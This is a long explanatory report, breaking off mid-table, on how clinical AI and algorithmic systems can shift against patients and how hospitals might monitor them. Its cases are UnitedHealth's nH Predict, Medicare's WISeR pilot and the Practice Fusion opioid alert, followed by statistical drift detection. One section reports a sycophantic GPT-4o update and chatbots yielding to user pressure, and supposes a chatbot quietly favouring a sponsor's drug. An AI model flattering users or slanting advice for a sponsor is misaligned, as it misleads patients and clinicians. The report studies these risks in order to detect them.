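UnitedHealth Group sells Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans that provide the benefits of Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. In November 2023 a group of patients and bereaved families sued the company over nH Predict, an algorithm from its subsidiary naviHealth. The algorithm compares a patient in a nursing facility with past patients and estimates, among other things, how long the stay will last. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used it in place of doctors to end coverage. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who was 91 when he broke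 his leg and ankle. According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, by the insurance critic Wendell Potter (2026), UnitedHealth stopped paying after about 19 days, and the family paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

UnitedHealth denies the central claim. In UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), its lawyers state that only physicians refuse coverage, and that they judge each case by Medicare's criteria without relying on nH Predict. Nurses and therapists who work as care coordinators can approve care but not refuse it. The coordinators use the tool to plan the patient's discharge and to help decide when to review whether the patient still qualifies.

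Even on that account, the algorithm could affect who loses coverage. A shorter estimate might lead to an earlier review, at which a physician can end coverage, although UnitedHealth says coordinators set the review dates using their own clinical judgment.

Potter also describes internal naviHealth documents, first reported by the news site STAT, that set a 2023 target for staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. Staff who missed the target risked discipline. Such a target would make the algorithm look more accurate, because its estimates are checked against the actual length of stay, which the insurer influences when it stops paying. If a patient goes home on the predicted day, the prediction counts as correct even if the patient wasn't ready to leave.

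News stories and social media posts often cite a "90% error rate" for nH Predict. The figure comes from the plaintiffs' allegation that about 90% of appealed refusals were reversed, and only about 0.2% of patients appealed. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so this doesn't show that 90% of all refusals were wrong. High reversal rates are also common across Medicare Advantage plans. By Potter's figures, patients appealed about 12% of the plans' refusals in 2023, and the plans reversed their decisions in more than 80% of those appeals.

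The refusal rate itself is a better reason for concern. *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This figure doesn't show how many of the additional refusals were wrong, or how much of the rise was due to the algorithm, since UnitedHealth brought in the company and its algorithm together.

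The court has not yet decided who is right. In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The two remaining claims are about contracts, mainly whether UnitedHealth kept its promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In March 2026 the court ordered the company to hand over documents about the algorithm's goals, the savings it expected, staff incentives and the work of its internal AI review board. The company did not have to hand over the algorithm's source code or the data behind it.

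In August, UnitedHealth Group asked in its *Defendants’ Motion to Amend* (2026) to add a defence called the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over rates that a regulator has accepted. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) allowed this in September. Magistrate Judge Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for a class action and says the case should be ready for trial in December 2027, but in September the court asked both sides to propose later dates. Humana, another large insurer that used nH Predict, faces a similar suit. If the plaintiffs win, they will have shown that UnitedHealth broke a promise about who decides, but not how many patients lost care they needed.

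### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, has rarely required doctors to ask for approval in advance. Since January 2026, a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) has required it in six states for more than a dozen procedures, including steroid injections into the spine and implanted nerve stimulators. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, hired private technology companies to review the requests and invited them to use AI.

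According to Hanson's November 2026 Newsweek article, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, the companies earn a share of the savings from requests that don't lead to a paid claim. The regional contractors that normally process Medicare claims receive only the cost of their reviews. CMS included safeguards. A human clinician must review every refusal, a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal, and poor quality scores reduce its pay. The appeal rule is the weakest because, judging by Medicare Advantage, most patients won't appeal.

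The doctors have a financial interest too. Yaver (2026), in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?*, strongly criticises WISeR but acknowledges the argument for it, that doctors paid for each service have a reason to order more. CMS cites an estimate that about a quarter of US health spending is waste. A patient who avoids a useless spinal injection is better off, even if others save money too.

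The approval requirement seems to have reduced the number of procedures. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarises a JAMA study by Neprash and Barnett that compared the pilot states with other states over the first six months. Spinal steroid injections fell by about 15% relative to the other states, and the other targeted services fell by about 20%. Services that CMS had planned to include but left out showed no significant change, which makes it more likely that the requirement caused the drop. The effect had faded by the second quarter. Neprash and Barnett could not tell whether the procedures that didn't happen would have been wasteful, so their results don't establish whether patients gained or lost.

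The evidence of delay is clearer. Hanson describes letters from CMS to the companies, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained through a lawsuit. In February, 459 requests in New Jersey were waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days, when the limit was three. CMS also questioned the "denial patterns" of the company in Washington state. In an April survey of 16 hospitals there, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that patients used to have within about two weeks. The New Jersey company, Genzeon, accepted full responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Arizona's company, Zyter, blamed a compressed start and said the problems were technical and had not affected its clinical reviews.

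Cohen (2026) concludes from about 1,000 pages of records that WISeR has caused widespread delays and denials of care, and cites reports of harm to patients (*New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, Electronic Frontier Foundation). Doctors and patients told Tahir (2026) that the pilot was "horrendous", while federal officials maintained that prior approval can reduce fraud and contain costs (*Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*). Hanson is more cautious, noting that the letters do not establish that patients lost care they needed. They are also mostly about late letters and a broken website, so they provide little evidence about whether the AI tends to refuse care.

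In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to repeal WISeR, and Congress has so far let the program continue. It is due to run until the end of 2031, and CMS may extend it to more regions and services.

### Billing after AI note-writing

US doctors charge different amounts for different levels of office visit, and the note has to justify the level. An AI scribe that captures more of the conversation may list more diagnoses and so support a higher charge for the same visit. Medicare Advantage plans also receive more money for patients with more diagnoses on record. Every line of the note can be true, so an accuracy check would find no errors, yet the patient may pay more for the same care. But doctors in a hurry leave things out, and a fuller note may correct an undercharge and help the next doctor who reads it.

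In the five-hospital study of AI scribes, the extra $167 a month came with about two extra patients a month, or roughly $80 per extra visit. A routine visit can easily bring in that much, so the extra visits could explain all of the increase, and these figures are not evidence that clinicians charged more for the same work. Averages can hide a change at particular clinics, though. A more direct test would have independent billing experts code the same recorded visits twice, once from the AI's note and once from a note the clinician had written alone.

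### The opioid alert at Practice Fusion

A third party can also pay to shape what software recommends. Practice Fusion gave doctors its electronic record system for free and made money partly from drug companies that sponsored alerts. In 2020 it admitted taking an illegal kickback to design an alert that would increase sales of extended-release opioids, highly addictive painkillers. The alert followed simple rules and was not clinical AI in the sense used here, but a sponsor could influence a machine-learning system in the same way.

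The case is unusually well documented because Practice Fusion accepted the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020) as true. Practice Fusion and the opioid maker first discussed software to screen patients for the risk of opioid abuse, but did not pursue it. By 2015 the maker was worried that doctors were prescribing lower doses. Practice Fusion offered it an alert "based on" the maker's "brand objectives", which included reaching patients who had never taken opioids. Practice Fusion's staff calculated that the alert would bring the maker 2,777 more patients and $8.5 million to $11.3 million in extra revenue, for a fee of just under $1 million.

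The alert ran from July 2016 until spring 2019 and appeared about 230 million times. It prompted doctors to record a pain score, question patients in pain more closely, and then choose a treatment from a menu. The maker's marketers had asked for extended-release opioids to be on the menu. It listed these opioids next to physical therapy and ordinary painkillers, with no reminder that the opioids were only for severe pain that other treatments couldn't control. A federal guideline from March 2016 recommended non-opioid treatments over opioids for chronic pain and advised doctors who did start opioids to begin with immediate-release ones. Staff at both companies who worked on the alert had the guideline but left its recommendations out.

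A test of the alert's accuracy would have shown few problems. The alert appeared when patients had reported pain, as intended, and every treatment it listed is right for some patients. But it presented a treatment of last resort as an ordinary option.

Practice Fusion admitted that the alert led to additional opioid prescriptions, but nobody knows how many. Doctors who received the alert prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who didn't. But doctors with many patients in pain would have seen more alerts and prescribed more opioids anyway, so the alert probably doesn't explain all of the difference. In December 2016, Practice Fusion presented data in which only 39% of patients on these opioids had less pain, the worst result of any treatment it had analysed, though these patients may have had the worst pain to begin with. A lawyer for the opioid maker considered pausing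 the programme, but it continued for more than two years.

Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million in total. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay Largest Criminal Fine in Vermont History*, over $26 million of this was for the criminal case, in which prosecutors agreed to defer the charges if the company met certain conditions. One condition was that an independent body approve any future sponsored alert. The rest of the money settled civil claims, including some about thirteen other sponsored alerts. No court ruled on those claims, so they remain allegations.

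The opioid maker was Purdue Pharma, which sold OxyContin. It pleaded guilty in November 2020 to conspiring with Practice Fusion, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Purdue Pharma L.P. Pleads Guilty To Federal Felonies*. Allscripts, which bought Practice Fusion in 2018, said the settlement concerned conduct from before the purchase, according to KFF Health News' *Health Tech Company Resolves Allegations It Helped Set Up System*. The alert stayed live into 2019, after the purchase.

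### Chatbots that please the user or the advertiser

Developers often tune chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. A model tuned this way can become sycophantic, telling users what they want to hear. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days for this reason. The company later explained that the update had given weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Results from standard tests and a small user trial had looked good before the release. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test that measured sycophancy.

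Chatbots also gave in to pressure in the experiment by Mishra and colleagues. A test that asks each medical question once, in neutral words, would therefore overstate how well a chatbot handles an insistent family. It would also not detect an update that made the chatbot give in sooner.

In 2014 a Practice Fusion employee was warned that letting a sponsor influence clinical decisions had legal implications that displaying a banner advertisement did not. The same distinction applies to chatbots. A reader can recognise and ignore an advertisement next to an answer, but can't easily see that a sponsor has affected the answer itself. A chatbot could favour a sponsor's drug without saying anything false, by mentioning it first, leaving out a cheaper alternative or describing one side effect in more detail than another.

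Mishra and colleagues tested pressure from users, so their results don't show how readily a model would follow an instruction from a sponsor or from the company that runs the chatbot. To find out, researchers would have to give the same model the same patients' questions with and without a commercial instruction, and have doctors compare the advice without knowing which is which.

### Four checks that could reveal a shift

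The simplest check is to keep a fixed set of cases and rerun them after every change to the model, its cut-offs or its instructions. In the home-nursing example, 200 of the 1,000 requests would switch from approval to refusal on the day the cut-off moved. Statistical tests for drift in the patients or the scores would miss this, since neither had changed. Generative systems can give different answers to the same case, so each case needs several runs before and after the change. Some cases should involve long conversations with a user who pushes back.

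Replaying cases can't reveal a bias that was there from the start. The cost-based algorithm and the opioid alert would both have passed, because their answers stayed the same. Replaying also tests only the software, so it would miss a new target for staff like the one Potter describes at naviHealth. And a manufacturer that knows the cases can make sure the system does well on them, so the deployer should keep some secret.

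A paired-case test checks for bias that was there from the start. The tester takes a case, changes only the payer, the price or the sponsor, and compares the two outputs. If a chatbot switches its recommendation to a different drug when that drug's maker becomes a sponsor, the sponsorship is affecting the advice. A clinician has to review the pairs whose outputs differ, because a difference may serve the patient, as when a chatbot suggests a cheaper drug to someone without insurance.

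This test fails when the bias works through something the tester didn't change. The algorithm that Obermeyer's team studied did not use race as an input, so changing a patient's race would not have changed the score. The test also misses a policy that is equally hard on everyone, such as the higher cut-off for home nursing. The opioid alert had no sponsor's name to swap, because Practice Fusion had designed it as an "unbranded" message.

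Another check is to track the mix of decisions over time and compare a random sample with the judgment of independent clinicians, who should not know what the system decided or be paid according to their answer. In the home-nursing example, refusals double from 20% to 40% of requests. Clinicians reviewing 100 random refusals each year would find about 20 wrong ones in the first year and about 35 in the second. Without that review, the rise in refusals could be taken to mean that the insurer had become better at spotting waste. The dispute over the 90% figure shows why appeals can't replace a random sample.

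Reviewers make mistakes too, and they often disagree about borderline cases. They also see only requests that were submitted and decided. If doctors in a WISeR state stop asking for a procedure because approval takes too long, no refusal appears in the sample. The sample would also have missed the 459 New Jersey requests that were still waiting for a decision letter. An auditor therefore also has to count the undecided requests and, as Neprash and Barnett did, the procedures that patients receive.

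The last check is to log every change to the system's objectives, thresholds and instructions, recording who asked for it, who approved it and how they expected it to affect costs or revenue. The log should also cover staff targets and sponsorship contracts. An audit of objectives can start by checking whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs, a question from the bias checklist mentioned above. Asking this about the cost-based algorithm would have pointed to the problem. For the opioid alert, an accurate log would have shown that a drug company's marketers had asked for their product to be on the menu. The documents that the court ordered UnitedHealth to produce would make up much of such a log, but the plaintiffs had to sue to get them.

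A log is useful only if people record the relevant facts in it. Practice Fusion's contract said the project would follow national guidelines and would not encourage use of the sponsor's products. One employee told colleagues to leave the expected return out of the written proposal and explain it to the client directly. When Purdue's lawyers finally reviewed the alert, the materials they received did not mention its commercial purpose. An auditor could have spotted the problem in an afternoon by comparing the menu with the federal guideline, but reading the official paperwork alone would not have revealed it.

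## How is a change in performance detected?

A system that is getting worse usually keeps producing scores and notes that look normal, so someone has to look for the decline. Staff first record how well the system performs when it comes into use. They then monitor its inputs and outputs, and obtain ground truth for a sample of patients to test whether performance has changed. If it has, they look for the cause and act on it.

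There is little evidence on how best to detect a change in performance. Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, searched the literature up to November 2023 and found 39 sources that described a specific method. Only nine reported that anyone had tested or used the method in care, and about two-thirds of the 39 were simulations, opinion papers or narrative reviews. The one official guideline they found gave few details and seemed to rely on ground truth being easy to get.

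### Baselines and early signals

A baseline should come from the hospital's own patients. The updated Epic sepsis model needed very different alarm settings in different health systems, so an average across them would have been a poor baseline for any one of them. The baseline also has to be tied to a known version of the software. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* recommends locking the version of each model released for clinical use, recording the data and software behind it, and reassessing its performance after any retraining or change of threshold.

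Some warning signs need no ground truth, so staff can see them the same day. Test results may start to arrive late or not at all, the system may flag more patients than it used to, or clinicians may overrule it more often.

Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, studied how useful such signals are by following four AI systems in routine use at a large healthcare organisation. Nobody retrained the models or changed their thresholds during the study. Calibration often worsened before the models became noticeably worse at ranking patients. Missing inputs and late data gave early warning of trouble, while checks against outcomes lagged because the outcomes took time to happen and to reach the records. Four anonymous systems in one organisation are too few to establish a general rule, and the study found associations rather than proven causes. But the pattern makes sense, because if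 a faulty connection stops sending blood results to a model, staff can see the gap the same day, while any harm to the model's predictions may take weeks to confirm.

Monthly averages will miss some failures. Guan and colleagues point out that a single unreadable image or extreme lab value can produce a confident wrong prediction, so a system also needs checks on each case.

### Changed data and worse performance

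Dolin and colleagues recommend testing separately for changed data and for worse performance.

A test for changed data compares recent patients with earlier ones. One version, the permutation test, first measures how much the two groups differ. The analyst then pools all the patients, shuffles them at random into two new groups of the same sizes and measures the difference again, repeating the process perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a difference at least as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. A test that covers only the model's inputs needs no ground truth.

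A test for worse performance does need it. The analyst chooses a measure such as sensitivity and decides between two hypotheses:

no unacceptable decline: M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ

unacceptable decline: M₀ − M₁ > τ

A hospital can test whether performance has fallen from its baseline, M₀, to its recent level, M₁, by more than τ, the largest decline the hospital will tolerate. It can instead set a fixed minimum and test whether M₁ has fallen below it.

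The data can change while performance stays the same. Suppose a hospital opens a clinic for older people, and its model works equally well at every age. The data test will detect a large change, but the model needs no repair. (The change may still matter for other reasons. As Rotalinti and colleagues note, more patients may now score above the threshold for treatment, which means more work for the staff.)

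Performance can also get worse while the inputs stay the same, for instance when a new guideline redefines the disease. A test of the inputs can't detect this. Dolin and colleagues therefore include patients' outcomes in the data test, but then that test needs ground truth too. A hospital that checks accuracy only after an alarm about its inputs will miss this kind of decline, so it should also check accuracy on a schedule.

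The performance test also favours the model, because it assumes that there has been no unacceptable decline until the data show otherwise, which data from only a few patients rarely will. Failing to find a decline doesn't demonstrate that performance has held up, although Dolin and colleagues describe the test as useful for demonstrating this. A hospital that wants reassurance should instead assume that performance is unacceptable until there is enough evidence that it isn't.

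A model's average performance can stay the same while its errors shift from one group of patients to another. Dolin and colleagues suggest marking each prediction as right or wrong and testing whether the link between patients' characteristics and wrong predictions has changed. This could reveal, for example, that a model had improved for men but worsened for women.

### Control charts and false alarms

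Frequent testing finds problems sooner but produces more false alarms. If a hospital runs a test at the 5% significance level every month, each time on a new set of patients, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year even if nothing is wrong (1 − 0.95¹²).

Control charts, which come from factory quality control, are designed for repeated checks. A Shewhart chart plots each new value and gives an alarm if the value falls outside fixed limits, usually three standard deviations on either side of the baseline. It is good at catching sudden large changes. A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart adds up small deviations, so it is better at catching a small change that persists.

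Suppose a tool assesses 400 patients a month and normally flags 40 of them, with a standard deviation of 6. The Shewhart limits are 22 and 58. For the CUSUM chart, the hospital ignores the first three extra flags each month, adds up the rest, and investigates if the total passes 25.

| Month | Patients flagged | Flags above 43 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 52 | 9 | 13 |
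| 3 | 45 | 2 | 15 |
| 4 | 51 | 8 | 23 |
| 5 | 50 | 7 | 30 |

No single month comes near the Shewhart limit of 58, but the CUSUM chart gives an alarm in month 5. The CUSUM total would fall in a month with fewer than 43 flags, though never below zero. A third type, the EWMA (exponentially weighted moving average) chart, suits slow drifts and plots an average that gives recent months more weight.

This alarm would show only that the tool is flagging more people. Those people might really be ill, for instance because of an outbreak. To track accuracy, the hospital would have to plot a measure such as the share of true cases the tool misses, which requires knowing which patients were actually ill.

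Charts reduce false alarms but don't eliminate them. With limits at three standard deviations, about one point in 370 falls outside by chance. A hospital that checks 50 charts every week would get about seven false alarms a year. Dolin and colleagues point to statistical methods that limit the share of false alarms across many charts.

### Late or missing ground truth

Ground truth can take years to become available, as with interval cancers in breast screening, and sometimes it never does. A patient whose scan looks clear may have no further tests, or may fall ill later and go to a different hospital.

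One response is to use an earlier event as a stand-in for the outcome. For a model that predicts death within 30 days, *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) suggested tracking deaths within five days, according to the review by Andersen and colleagues. Results would arrive 25 days sooner. But this would miss a decline in performance that affected only patients who die later, and the link between early and late deaths may change. Other stand-ins, such as billing codes, can be wrong from the start.

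Another response is to pay experts to review a sample of cases. Dolin and colleagues suggest choosing the cases where the model's predictions are least certain, since it often performs worst on these. This finds more errors for the same money. But the model's error rate will be higher in this sample than across all patients, so the analyst has to correct for how the cases were chosen or add a random sample.

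Even prompt and complete outcome data can be misleading if the system's warnings led to treatment that prevented the predicted event. The next section discusses this problem.

### How many patients it takes

How precisely a hospital can measure sensitivity depends on how many true cases it sees. Suppose a tool's sensitivity was 90% at the start, and the hospital wants to notice if it falls to 80%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall, which statisticians call 80% power. If p₀ is the old sensitivity and p₁ the new one, the usual approximation for the number of true cases is:

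n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% one-sided test and the 80% power. The formula gives [(1.645 × 0.3 + 0.842 × 0.4) / 0.1]², or about 69 true cases. If 5% of patients have the disease, the hospital needs ground truth for about 1,380 patients to find 69 cases. The hospital would raise the alarm if the tool caught about 84% of those cases or fewer.

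Small changes in the question have a large effect on the answer.

| What the hospital wants to do | True cases | Patients at 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a fall from 90% to 80% | 69 | 1,380 |
| Detect a fall from 90% to 85% | 253 | 5,060 |
| Detect a fall from 90% to 80%, with the baseline also estimated from a sample | 157 in each period | 3,140 in each period |
| Show that sensitivity is below 85% when it is really 80% | 342 | 6,840 |
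| Show that sensitivity is above 80% when it is still 90% | 83 | 1,660 |

The figure of 69 applies only if the hospital knows the original sensitivity exactly. If the original sensitivity was also estimated from a modest sample, the third row is more realistic. The fourth row gives the figure if the hospital tolerates a decline of up to five percentage points before acting, and the last row gives the figure if the burden of proof is reversed.

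A small hospital that uses the tool on 100 patients a month sees about five true cases a month, so it needs nearly 14 months to collect 69, even if it obtains ground truth for every patient. If sensitivity fell to 80% at the start of that period, the tool would miss about 14 people instead of 7, and the test would still have a one-in-five chance of failing to detect the drop. Collecting 69 cases from a group that makes up a tenth of the patients would take more than 11 years. A promise to monitor every subgroup at such a hospital therefore means little unless it is limited to detecting very large failures.

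Checking only the patients the tool flagged would save the hospital effort and show how many of the flags were right, but it wouldn't find the cases the tool missed, because those are among the patients it didn't flag.

Hospitals can detect a change faster by pooling their results. Twenty hospitals of this size would see 69 true cases in about three weeks. Pooling works well when the software has changed at every hospital, but it can hide a local fault. If sensitivity fell to 80% at only one of the twenty, the pooled figure would fall from 90% to 89.5%. Hospitals therefore need pooled figures to detect a bad software release quickly and local charts to detect a fault at one site, such as a badly adjusted scanner.

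### Other models in place of ground truth

Researchers at Stanford have tried to avoid the wait by comparing a system with other models that do the same job. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) studied a commercial tool that looks for bleeding inside the skull on CT scans. They trained five models of different designs to do the same task. Each model reads the scan independently and answers yes or no, and the share that agree with the tool measures confidence in its answer. Hospitals rarely have access to the tool's inner workings, and the method doesn't require it.

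Fang and colleagues compared an FDA-cleared tool with five other models on 2,919 scans. The tool was wrong on 592 of them. Disagreement is a useful warning, because the tool was wrong about 35% of the time when at least one model disagreed with it, compared with about 9% when all five agreed.

But in 138 of the 592 errors, nearly a quarter, all five models agreed with the wrong answer. In 117 of those, the wrong answer was "no bleeding". The scans mostly showed very faint bleeds, or features that looked like bleeding but weren't. The proposed rules would have given a radiologist more confidence in the tool in these cases. Models trained for the same task on similar scans tend to get the same scans wrong, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent opinions.

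The value of the warnings also depends on how common bleeding is. Fang and colleagues estimated the effect at three rates, close to those among their hospital's emergency patients, inpatients and outpatients.

| Scans with bleeding | Tool reports bleeding: gain in accuracy | Tool reports bleeding: false alarms | Tool reports none: gain in accuracy | Tool reports none: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
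| 30% | 4.7% | 0.89% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| 15% | 11% | 0.45% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 38% | 0.14% | 0.41% | 1.4% |

A false alarm here is a warning about a correct answer. When the tool reports bleeding, the warnings look worthwhile however common bleeding is. When it reports none and bleeding is rare, they mostly waste the radiologist's time. The accuracy gains are best cases because they assume that radiologists correct the errors they are warned about. The gains are also relative to the tool's accuracy without warnings, so they aren't directly comparable with the false-alarm rates.

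Hospitals could also track agreement over time, and Fang and colleagues suggest that a change from its usual level might reveal drift. The idea is reasonable, but the study did not demonstrate it. A new scanner might cause all six models to make the same errors, so agreement would stay high while accuracy fell.

The method also still needs some ground truth, because someone has to label the scans that train the five models. The full training set had 18,370 scans, although the benefit of adding more began to level off at around 10,000. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the method performed differently across gender, age and racial groups. A hospital would therefore have to check the monitor for gaps between these groups, as it does for the tool.

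### FAMOS: monitoring across two NHS trusts

Most hospitals use AI from several companies and would struggle to build a separate monitor for each. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a shared monitoring system at two NHS trusts, which run public hospitals in the UK. "Federated" means each trust processes its own patients' data and sends only summaries to a central dashboard. The software belongs to Newton's Tree, a London company where some of the researchers work.

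In this simulation study, the researchers ran old chest X-rays, 898 from one site and 564 from the other, through two commercial AI products as if the patients had just arrived. FAMOS monitored the images, the AI's findings, and how often human readers agreed with those findings.

To monitor the images, the researchers turned each one into a set of numbers and looked for unusual combinations. This flagged 78 of the 898 images at the first site, and most had a real problem, such as a badly positioned patient or an implant in view. However, the researchers had set the cut-off to flag a little under a tenth of the images, whatever their quality. The 78 images are therefore worth checking, but the fact that there were 78 is not evidence of drift.

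FAMOS monitored the findings with CUSUM charts adjusted for patients' age and sex. The researchers used the early cases to estimate how often each product should report each finding. Each chart then added up the evidence that the odds of a report had doubled or halved. They set the alarm limits by simulating 5,000 sequences in which nothing had changed and choosing the limit that about 5% of them would cross.

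Most charts stayed within their limits. One product began to report a type of lung shadow more often and two changes in the aorta less often, and the other reported more masses in the middle of the chest. With 5% limits, about one chart in 20 gives a false alarm, and the researchers did not correct for running many charts. They acknowledge that some of these four signals may be due to chance.

In the readers' part of the study, four readers at each site looked at X-rays with the AI's findings and accepted or rejected those findings, in ten sessions over three months. At the first site, agreement with the AI stayed about the same. At the second, it rose from about 71% in the first session to 83% in the tenth, according to the researchers' statistical model, although no single reader's chart crossed its limits. The readers may have come to rely on the AI too much, or learned when it was right.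 Without ground truth, the study can't show which.

FAMOS showed that one system can monitor two companies' products at two trusts without moving patients' records, with results reaching the dashboard in about 20 seconds. It did not show that the system detects real declines in performance, because neither company updated its software during the study, the researchers introduced no faults, and there was no ground truth to reveal any that occurred naturally. A good next test would be to alter some of the images or swap in an older version of the AI, and measure how long the system takes to raise an alarm.

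The study's platform kept raw monitoring data for only 30 days, so the second site's images and findings were gone by the time the researchers tried to extract them. A hospital investigating harm to a patient months later would have the same problem.

### Checking free text

A scribe's note or a chatbot's answer has no single correct version to compare it with. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues combine questions with fixed answers, automated graders, and expert review.

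Testers can rerun questions with fixed answers after every update, like the replayed cases described earlier. But these questions can't detect a change in what users ask, and people adapt their questions as they get used to a system. A model may also have seen published questions during training, which would inflate its score. To test an AI scribe, a hospital could use recordings of staged consultations and a list of facts that each note must contain, such as a drug allergy.

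Experts can judge whether an answer is safe and useful as well as correct, but they are slow and expensive, and they disagree. According to Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues, two physicians' ratings commonly diverge by 30–40% or more. If a different doctor reviews the notes each month, a change in the scores may reflect the change of doctor rather than a change in the AI. Hospitals can reduce this problem by having several reviewers rate some of the same notes, and by mixing old notes with new ones without telling the reviewers which are which.

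An automated grader is a language model that scores another model's output against written criteria. It can read every note, but it tends to score longer answers and answers from similar models higher. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend using a grader from a different family from the model it grades. They also want developers to validate graders against expert ratings.

The share of notes on which grader and experts agree can be a very misleading measure of the grader. If 2% of notes contain a serious error, a grader that passes every note will agree with the experts 98% of the time and catch nothing. A grader is a diagnostic test for bad notes, so it should be judged by its sensitivity and specificity. Suppose it catches 80% of notes with a serious error and wrongly fails 5% of the good ones. At the 2% error rate, it will fail 6.5% of all notes, and most of those will be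 fine. If the true error rate doubles to 4%, the share it fails rises only to 8%, which someone watching the dashboard could easily dismiss as noise.

Measuring the grader's sensitivity also requires a large sample. At an error rate of 2%, experts would have to read about 3,450 notes to find 69 bad ones. Planting errors in good notes and counting how many the grader finds takes less work, although planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. The hospital should also keep the grader's version fixed, because if the grader and the scribe change in the same month, nobody can tell which one caused a change in the score.

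Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues suggest having several AI checks clear low-risk answers and send doubtful ones to clinicians, which saves the clinicians' time for hard cases. But Stanford's scans show how several models can agree on a wrong answer, so clinicians should also read a random sample of the cleared answers.

### How large a change counts

A statistically significant change is one that chance is unlikely to explain, but it may still be too small to matter. A company with results from a million patients could detect a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 89.5%, while the small hospital described above might fail to confirm a far more serious fall of ten points.

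In a paper by Rotalinti and colleagues, an expert group judges a change by its speed, size, cause and impact. They count a change over days or weeks as abrupt and one over five to ten years as gradual. They propose a warning threshold that triggers closer monitoring and a higher action threshold that triggers intervention. An abrupt, large change in a system that decides who needs urgent care might justify switching it off while staff investigate. A slow, small change in a screening tool may need only recalibration at the next planned update.

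There can't be a universal limit on how far performance may fall, because the same fall in a percentage can harm patients by very different amounts. In the earlier net-benefit example, where prevalence is 5%, a ten-point fall in sensitivity makes the tool miss five more sick people in every 1,000 patients, and a five-point fall in specificity makes it give about 48 more false alarms. That example treats one true positive as worth nine false positives, so these losses are about equal. A hospital that allowed a five-point fall in both would tolerate about twice as much harm from false alarms as from missed cases.

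A hospital should set action thresholds in terms of patients, such as the number of extra missed cases a year it would accept. It should set them before it sees the results, when nobody yet has a reason to excuse poor ones. It also has to check that it can detect a change as small as the threshold. A threshold of five points is of little use to a hospital that would need years to confirm a fall of that size. If a looser threshold would be clinically unacceptable, the hospital needs to pool data, pay for more ground truth or limit what it uses the tool for.

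An unexpected improvement is also worth investigating. A model may seem to have improved because it has started receiving information recorded after the doctor's diagnosis, as happened in some tests of the old Epic sepsis model.

Once a change in performance passes the threshold, someone has to find the cause. Rotalinti and colleagues suggest first confirming that performance is worse, then looking for changes in the patients or the measurements, and then checking whether the way the disease is defined or recorded has changed. These checks only narrow down the likely causes, and when several things have changed together, there is no reliable way to tell how much each contributed.

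Knowing the cause matters because the obvious remedy, retraining the model on recent data, is often the wrong one. If a laboratory starts sending a result in different units, for example, the fix is to convert the units. A model retrained on the mixed-up numbers would go wrong again as soon as the laboratory corrected its mistake. *High Time for Pathology AI* treats retraining as an option to consider after the investigation, and recommends a plan for restoring the previous version if an update fails.

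## How can anyone tell whether patients are still better off?

Retraining can also go wrong even when the records are accurate. A useful system changes patients' care, so the records show what happened to patients who had its help. Judging whether they were better off also requires knowing what would have happened without it, which the records can't show.

### Why a useful alert can look inaccurate

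Suppose a hospital runs an alert silently, before anyone acts on it, and 60% of the patients it flags deteriorate. Staff then start acting on the alert. It flags 100 patients, of whom 60 would deteriorate without treatment. Staff treat all 100 and prevent half of those deteriorations. The records now show that 30% of flagged patients deteriorated, so someone watching for performance drift would conclude that the alert had become half as accurate. Its net benefit, calculated from the same records, would also fall.

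Sensitivity is no more reliable. If another 45 patients deteriorate without being flagged in each period, the alert caught 60 of 105 cases (57%) in the silent test and now seems to catch 30 of 75 (40%).

The same 30 events could also have a much worse explanation.

| What is going on | Would deteriorate without the alert | Do deteriorate | Effect of the alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alert works and staff act on it | 60 | 30 | 30 fewer |
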